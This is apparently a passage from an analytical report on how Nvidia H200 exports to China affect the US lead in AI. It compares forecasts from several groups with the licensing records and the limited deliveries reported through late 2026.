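AI Futures also argues that Chinese talent could not make up for the compute gap. In its model, having 1,000 times as many researchers, all as productive as the best humans, speeds up progress by a factor of only 25, so it thinks a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times would make almost no difference. That seems to understate the effect, because if returns diminish at a constant rate, two to four times as many researchers would speed up progress by a factor of 1.4 to 1.9. The effect could be smaller, since some of the 25-fold gain comes from having better researchers, not just more of them.

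The group's strongest claim is that with weak enforcement of chip controls, a slight American lead in 2027 would shrink to almost nothing by 2030, while strict enforcement would preserve a strong lead until 2035 or later. The forecast depends mostly on how soon China can make its own advanced chips. The group expects significant production in the early 2030s, or the late 2030s if the United States also restricts key equipment and components. It doesn't estimate the effect of a limited number of licensed chips.

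### Anthropic's 12 to 24 months

Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that it "may be possible to lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. The main conditions are that the United States stops chip smuggling, Chinese use of restricted chips in foreign data centres, and distillation. Anthropic estimated that the lead was then "at least several months".

The lower end of the range is reasonable. IFP's estimate implies a lead of about 13 months without distillation, even if Chinese companies keep their rented chips. Anthropic also cites a study that found the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector under stronger restrictions. That ratio implies a lead of about 11 months with shared algorithms and 18 months with delayed ones.

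A 24-month lead is much harder to get from these figures. At IFP's 3.25 months per doubling, it would take a compute ratio of about 170. If new algorithms reached China with a delay, a ratio of 25 would be enough, but American companies would then have to keep their research secret as well as withhold their chips. Anthropic argues that the lead would compound, because more compute allows more experiments and AI models increasingly help to build their successors. That could make 24 months possible, but Anthropic doesn't estimate how large the effect would be.

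Licensed chips are only a small part of Anthropic's argument. The company lists looser chip controls as one of several reasons China might be only a few months behind in 2028, along with distillation, overseas compute and weak controls on chipmaking equipment. It doesn't say by how many months each would narrow the gap.

Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories it wants to restrict, and much of the public evidence about distillation comes from its own records. But its measures against distillers might cost it 5 to 7 percent of revenue, so its concern doesn't seem purely commercial.

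The American rental rule and the new defences against distillation will partly test the claim. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* suggested that together they could increase the lag from between three and six months to about nine. IFP estimates that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI compute. Losing all of it would add 1.3 to 2.1 months, so most of an increase to nine months would have to come from the loss of distillation. IFP's 6.5-month estimate easily allows for that, but the nine-month lag is still a forecast.

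### Sacks, the White House and Nvidia

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said in June 2025 that China was not years behind in AI: "Maybe they’re 3-6 months." He was warning against too much AI regulation, according to *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says* (Alper, 2025). TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models* reports that the White House later clarified that he meant AI models, and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind.

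Sacks was describing how far behind Chinese models were, so his figure can be checked directly against measured lags. It was a fair estimate at the time. In May, the security company Recorded Future (2025) had also put the lag at about three to six months, and Alibaba's July model fell within that range. The lag grew only later in the year. In April 2025, Lennart Heim of RAND had predicted in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that China would match American models that year, which didn't happen.

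Sacks later put the lead at "six to nine months" and said that every month counts. 80,000 Hours, which wants more caution in AI development, points out that he also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad. If his estimate is right and the lead depends on compute, exports at the cap would shorten it by about 1.0 to 1.8 months. Sacks could reply that slowing Huawei would justify that loss. But four days after Trump announced the H200 decision, Sacks said that China was "rejecting our chips", apparently because it wanted semiconductor independence (Commersant's *China to Limit Access to Nvidia’s H200 Chips Despite Trump Export Approval*).

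Albergotti (2025) reports in *The biggest fear in the AI race* that the administration privately argued that H200 volumes would be too low to matter and that licensed buyers would stay about 18 months behind the best chips. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the hope of slowing Huawei, because if China bought too few H200s to affect its AI capability, those purchases would also take little business from Huawei.

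The 18 months is the age of the chips and would not mean an 18-month lead in AI. McGuire, quoted by Quartz, used the same figure to argue that the sales would negate America's biggest advantage. An H200 cluster costs about 1.45 times as much as a B300 cluster with the same FP8 speed. A Chinese developer with an American-sized budget and no limit on purchases would therefore be about 2.8 months behind with delayed algorithms, or 11 months behind if American developers did all their training in FP4. McGuire's claim is closer to the truth if sales are unlimited, but most Chinese developers have much less money to spend than American developers.

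Nvidia has long complained that the controls help foreign competitors. It also argues that they cost American taxpayers tens of billions of dollars and reduce American influence. It says its chips are "not weapons" and that the United States benefits when approved businesses buy American. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has warned that China is "nanoseconds behind". No measurement of models or chips supports that claim if it is taken literally, but Nvidia's argument about competitors doesn't depend on it.

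The technology writer Ben Thompson makes the same argument but doesn't share Nvidia's financial interest. He says the United States traditionally sold rivals older technology and kept the best for itself, which gave them less reason to develop alternatives. He thinks the current controls hurt Nvidia and encourage China to become independent, without stopping Huawei from building systems that can train large models. The benefit he expects from sales would come years later, and nobody can weigh it against the months China gains now without an estimate of how much the sales slow Chinese chipmakers.

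Nvidia has a lot of money at stake. Huang valued the Chinese data centre market at $50 billion for 2025, and Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that H200 sales could bring in $10 billion a year, or about 370,000 chips at the reported price of $27,000 each. 80,000 Hours cites a New York Times finding that Sacks held stakes in 449 AI-related companies while he was shaping AI policy. Sacks says ethics officials approved the arrangement.

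### Carnegie: the number of chips matters most

In *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary published four days after Trump's announcement, Phillips-Robins (2025) argued that the number of chips sold would matter far more than the decision to allow the H200. Selling a couple of hundred thousand would help the buyers but leave the United States with a large advantage, while selling several million could transform the AI race.

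The compute figures support this. The table assumes that every chip adds to the 2 million H200-equivalents China had at the end of 2025. The last column scales the measured seven-month lag using a compute ratio of 6.5.

| H200s sold | Increase in China's compute | Months saved, delayed algorithms | Months saved, shared algorithms | Months saved, scaled to measured lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 10% | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
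| 890,000 (the cap) | 45% | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 2 million | 100% | 5.2 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| 3 million | 150% | 6.8 | 4.1 | 3.4 |

Phillips-Robins thought that if sales stayed in the low hundreds of thousands, many of the chips would replace smuggled or rented ones, which would further reduce the figure in the first row. But he overstates the effect of unlimited sales, because he describes IFP's ratios of compute from one year's new chips as ratios of installed compute.

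He also expected the administration to keep control of how many chips are sold, since officials can limit each licence and revoke it at any time. In May 2025 Trump promised Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates millions of Nvidia chips, but six months later the Commerce Department had approved 35,000. This control is most useful if the United States approves chips in small batches.

Phillips-Robins was more worried about other countries' export controls than about months of progress. Washington had spent years persuading Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan to restrict their own sales to China, and he thought they might now ask why they should continue. That could affect the lead later, because China's ability to make its own chips depends partly on whether the Dutch company ASML is allowed to sell it lithography machines.

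## How many H200s reached China by late 2026?

Between 20,000 and 90,000 licensed H200s had probably reached mainland China by 17 November 2026, when Nvidia said it was no longer shipping them. BIS had licensed hundreds of thousands, and about 600,000 were in Hong Kong because the Chinese government would not approve large imports. The chips that arrived added about 1 to 5 percent to China's compute.

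### December to August: many licences, few chips

In December 2025, Nvidia told Chinese customers that it planned to ship 40,000 to 80,000 H200s from existing stock by mid-February, according to a Reuters report relayed in tportal's *Nvidia do sredine veljače namjerava započeti s isporukama H200 čipova Kini*. Beijing had not yet approved any purchases. China's National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) and Ministry of Industry and Information Technology were asking Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they wanted and what for. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* adds that the officials were considering import limits tied to purchases of Chinese chips.

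By January, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered over 2 million H200s, but that month customs authorities told agents that the chips could not enter China. Beijing nevertheless authorised Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to buy 400,000 early in the year, according to *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a survey of Chinese commentary by Wang and Delach, student analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They write that customers had not turned these approvals into purchase orders. Many of the 2 million "orders" were therefore probably requests for an allocation rather than firm commitments.

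Washington also caused some of the delay. In early February the State Department was pressing for tighter conditions and a national security review before anyone received a licence. By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had not delivered any. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* cites a Reuters report that the companies had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government, which was reacting to unspecified changes on the American side.

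*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in mid-July that the group of licensed buyers had grown but deliveries remained negligible. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress the same month that shipments had begun but were very few.

Beijing then relaxed its position slightly. Officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. The total might be under 200,000, and officials wanted the companies to prioritise Chinese chips for inference. (The technology publication The Information reported this in July, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.)

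The first substantial deliveries came soon afterwards. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, published on 19 August, cites a Financial Times report that ByteDance and Tencent had each received roughly 10,000 chips in the preceding weeks. The NDRC was approving each purchase individually, and regulators wanted buyers to keep most of their allowance in Hong Kong rather than on the mainland.

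### What BIS licensed

Licensing data is normally confidential, but on 19 November Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the records for the H200 and AMD's MI325X. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million chips and BIS had approved more than 879,000.

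That is very close to CNAS's estimate of the American cap, 890,000 H200-equivalents, but the match may be a coincidence. CNAS expected almost all of the chips to be Nvidia's, whereas AMD has a large share of the approvals listed in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026).

| Buyer | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 75,000 | none listed |
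| ByteDance | about 75,000 | about 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | about 75,000 |
| DiDi | 24,780 | 75,000 |

AMD's approvals for these buyers come to about 225,000 chips. IFP had estimated that the 50 percent rule would let AMD export only 29,600. AMD may have sold many more MI325Xs in the United States than IFP assumed, but probably not seven times as many. BIS may instead count only actual shipments against the cap, since a licence just sets a maximum. Or BIS may not have enforced the cap.

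Subtracting AMD's 225,000 from the total leaves at most about 655,000 for Nvidia. That is well below the H200 cap of roughly 850,000 and slightly below the about 700,000 H200s Nvidia had in stock in late 2025. The approvals are therefore consistent with BIS limiting Nvidia to chips it had already made, as BIS's conditions on American supply seemed to require.

The recipients were more controversial. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon lists all four as Chinese military companies. Together they account for 31 percent of the approved chips, which McGuire called "astonishing". The January rule bars military users, but a listed company would not necessarily use these chips for military work. Nvidia said the approvals came with strict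 conditions and limited volumes, and the Commerce Department pointed to the security requirements in its rule.

Mathur writes that the records mark the approved orders as "not shipped". Those entries were probably out of date by November, because the records cover December 2025 to May 2026 and Nvidia has since reported licensed sales.

### $2.4 billion of sales and 600,000 chips in Hong Kong

Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Colette Kress, by then its interim chief executive, gave the figure on an earnings call on 17 November, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The sales were about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter.

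Financial Express (2026) points out that Nvidia did not break down the $2.4 billion, and the Hopper generation includes the H20 as well as the H200. Some reports nevertheless treated the whole amount as H200 sales. If all of it came from H200s at the reported Chinese price of $27,000 each, Nvidia sold about 89,000 of them.

Eleven days before the call, Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. At $27,000 each, they would be worth $16.2 billion, almost seven times what Nvidia sold in the quarter. Nvidia had delivered very few by July, so it can't have sold most of them earlier either.

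The most likely explanation is that Nvidia still owned most of the chips in Hong Kong. A company normally records a sale when the customer takes control of the goods, so chips Nvidia still owned would not appear in its revenue, even if they were in Hong Kong. The Financial Times reported in August that Nvidia was holding around 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers, and these may be mostly the same chips.

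The quantities are also plausible. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in late 2025 and made roughly 250,000 more by March, for a total of about 950,000. The 600,000 in Hong Kong and the 89,000 Nvidia may have sold add up to 689,000, which leaves enough for its other customers. That sum is also close to the roughly 655,000 Nvidia chips that BIS had approved by May, and BIS may have approved more since.

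Estimating how many chips crossed into the mainland is harder. One of Reuters' sources said that several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. If "several" means three to five, they obtained 30,000 to 50,000 chips, worth $0.8 billion to $1.4 billion. The rest of Nvidia's $2.4 billion could be sales to smaller buyers, chips that Chinese companies bought but left in Hong Kong, or H20s.

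The lower end of the range, 20,000, counts only the deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent that the Financial Times reported. The upper end, about 90,000, assumes that every licensed Hopper sale was an H200 and that all of them reached the mainland. Neither figure includes anything Nvidia shipped between 25 October and the halt, or the small quantities that Reuters' sources said had arrived through intermediaries and indirect routes. About 50,000 is a reasonable central guess, but the reports of deliveries and of the Hong Kong stock all come from unnamed sources, and the firmest evidence is Nvidia's sales figure.

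The chips in Hong Kong are probably mostly idle. In eight-chip servers, 600,000 H200s would draw up to 765 megawatts, not counting cooling, and Tom's Hardware doubts that Hong Kong could supply that much power. While the chips are in storage, they add nothing to China's usable compute, and nobody else can use them either.

Prices on the mainland suggest that Beijing's restrictions, rather than weak demand, kept deliveries low. By the end of October a seller was offering an eight-chip H200 server for over 6 million yuan (about $900,000), roughly three times the price a year earlier. That is about $112,000 per chip, four times Nvidia's reported price. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) cautions that this was a quote and may not have led to a sale. It also cites a university procurement result that lists two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, about $66,000 at the same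 exchange rate, which is still more than twice Nvidia's reported price.

### Speed or self-reliance

The Chinese argument for buying H200s is mostly about time. Chinese companies have engineers and products, but too little compute to train models quickly or serve them widely. Wang and Delach cite the newspaper Securities Times, which reported that heavy training work still favoured the H100 and H200. They also cite a July 2025 interview in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, which acknowledged that the Nvidia chip then available to China could not meet the needs of models with a trillion parameters. (They call that chip the H200, but they must mean the H20, because the United States had not yet allowed the H200.)

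Opponents mainly worry about dependence. The United States cut off the H20 without warning after Chinese companies had built systems around it, and could do the same with the H200. Economic Daily, a state newspaper, argued in December that a temporary loosening could not repair the trust that erratic American policy had damaged. Chinese chipmakers also need large customers to improve their products, and would lose some of those customers to Nvidia. Once a company has written its code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, switching to Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is expensive.

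The Trump administration hoped that sales would create lock-in, and Chinese commentators gave the risk of lock-in as a reason to refuse the chip. If both are right that it would happen, Beijing had good reason to limit purchases.

Beijing also objected on security grounds. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, which Nvidia denied having built. The American terms for the H200 made this worry worse by requiring the chips to pass through the United States. According to Engadget, Beijing feared that they might arrive with hidden vulnerabilities. None of these reports includes evidence of a backdoor. But American lawmakers have proposed a bill, which Nvidia opposes, that would require location checks on advanced chips, so it is plausible that Washington wants some control over exported chips. The concern looks weaker for the H200, since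 Nvidia's own location software seems to work only on newer chips.

By the summer Beijing had decided to allow small numbers of H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and to steer companies towards Chinese chips for inference. This gives the leading developers some help while leaving Huawei most of the market. It also deprives those developers of a lot of compute, which they have looked for elsewhere. In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered over 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price of more than $35 billion. These cards may not all arrive, because Beijing has blocked imports of a similar card before.

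### Nvidia stops shipping

Kress told analysts on 17 November that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent.

Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter also leaves out data centre chip sales to China. The forecast alone is weak evidence that shipments had stopped, because Nvidia's August forecast for the quarter to October left out these sales too, and Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of the chips to China. Kress's statement that they had stopped is much stronger evidence.

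Political pressure may have contributed. Jensen Huang, the most vocal advocate of selling to China, had resigned as chief executive on 12 November, and members of Congress were demanding tighter controls. Nvidia's board set up a committee on national security and export controls on 17 November, the day after BIS issued its rule on rented compute.

Nvidia also had strong commercial reasons to stop shipping H200s. Jacob Feldgoise, a CSET researcher quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), said that China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped. Nvidia already had far more H200s in Hong Kong than Beijing was letting in. It isn't clear whether the halt also prevents Nvidia from selling the chips already in Hong Kong.

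Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, two days after Nvidia's announcement. The meeting does not seem to have restarted the sales. *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, a Reuters explainer published in Business Standard a week later, still describes case-by-case licensing for the H200 and mentions no new agreement. Reuters expected Congress to pass an annual defence bill in December that might include the location requirement. The requirement could give Beijing another reason to refuse American chips.

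### Deliveries compared with the forecasts

The table compares a delivery of 50,000 H200s with the main forecasts, limits and plans.

| | H200s | Share that 50,000 represents |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire's scenario for 2026 | 3 million | 2% |
| Reported Chinese orders, January 2026 | over 2 million | under 3% |
| American cap on the H200, as CNAS estimated it | 850,000 | 6% |
| Beijing's authorisation for three companies, early 2026 | 400,000 | 13% |
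| Upper limit on Chinese approvals, reported in July | 200,000 | 25% |
| Nvidia's plan for mid-February | 40,000–80,000 | 63–125% |

After almost a year, Nvidia had delivered about as many H200s as it had hoped to ship in the first two months.

Low deliveries count against the assumption that Beijing would let the chips in, but they don't show that McGuire's and IFP's arithmetic was wrong, because both modelled unlimited sales. Beijing kept tight limits on the H200 even after Washington had agreed to its sale. That is hard to reconcile with McGuire's view that China was only bargaining when it refused the H20, and Horowitz's doubts were more accurate.

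The administration had argued privately that volumes would be too low to matter. That has been true so far, but mainly because of Chinese government decisions. By May, BIS had approved up to 655,000 H200s, enough to add a third to the compute China had at the end of 2025. Phillips-Robins was right that the number of chips would matter more than the decision to allow them, though he expected the US government to control that number.

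### What the deliveries were worth in months

The conversion formulas give a very small gain for the chips that arrived. The table adds those chips to the 2 million H200-equivalents China had at the end of 2025. It assumes leading compute grows fivefold a year, and the last column also assumes shared algorithms improve threefold.

| H200s added | Increase in China's compute | Time saved, delayed algorithms | Time saved, shared algorithms |
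|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1% | 2 days | 1 day |
| 50,000 | 2.5% | 6 days | 3 days |
| 90,000 | 4.5% | 10 days | 6 days |
| 600,000 (the Hong Kong stock) | 30% | 2.0 months | 1.2 months |

For example, 50,000 chips multiply China's compute by 1.025. That is equivalent to ln 1.025 ÷ ln 5 = 0.015 years, or about six days. No measurement of AI capability is precise enough to detect a change that small.

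The Hong Kong stock would have mattered more, but its effect shrinks the longer the chips stay there. If China's other compute doubled during 2026 to 4 million H200-equivalents, releasing the 600,000 chips at the end of the year would save about one month instead of two, assuming delayed algorithms.

The effect on a single company could be larger. A cluster of 10,000 H200s running at a third of its rated speed could perform about 12 times as many operations in three months as Moonshot used to train Kimi K2 Thinking. ByteDance and Tencent each received enough chips for a large training run, though both already had access to other Nvidia chips.

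### Licensed H200s and the Chinese models of 2026

Licensed H200s arrived too late to have caused most of China's progress in 2026. DeepSeek V4 was available by April, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. The first known sizable deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came around August. A few chips may have arrived by July, but far too few and too late to train those models. The developers must have used chips they already had, smuggled or rented chips, or Chinese ones.

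The answer is less certain for models released in the last months of the year. A company that received 10,000 H200s in August could by November have used them to run experiments, carry out the later stages of training, or train a smaller model. No report on the deliveries links the chips to a particular model.

Hardware traces in the weights of Chinese models can't show how many H200s reached China, because a licensed H200 would leave the same kind of trace as a smuggled or rented one. The Hopper traces in Alibaba's and Tencent's newest models are therefore not evidence that either company trained them on licensed chips.

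Chinese developers kept up in 2026 without licensed H200s, but they still had smuggled and rented Nvidia chips, including Blackwells. Their 2026 models therefore don't show how they would have done without those chips, or whether, or how much, the other 600,000 H200s would have helped if Beijing had let them in.
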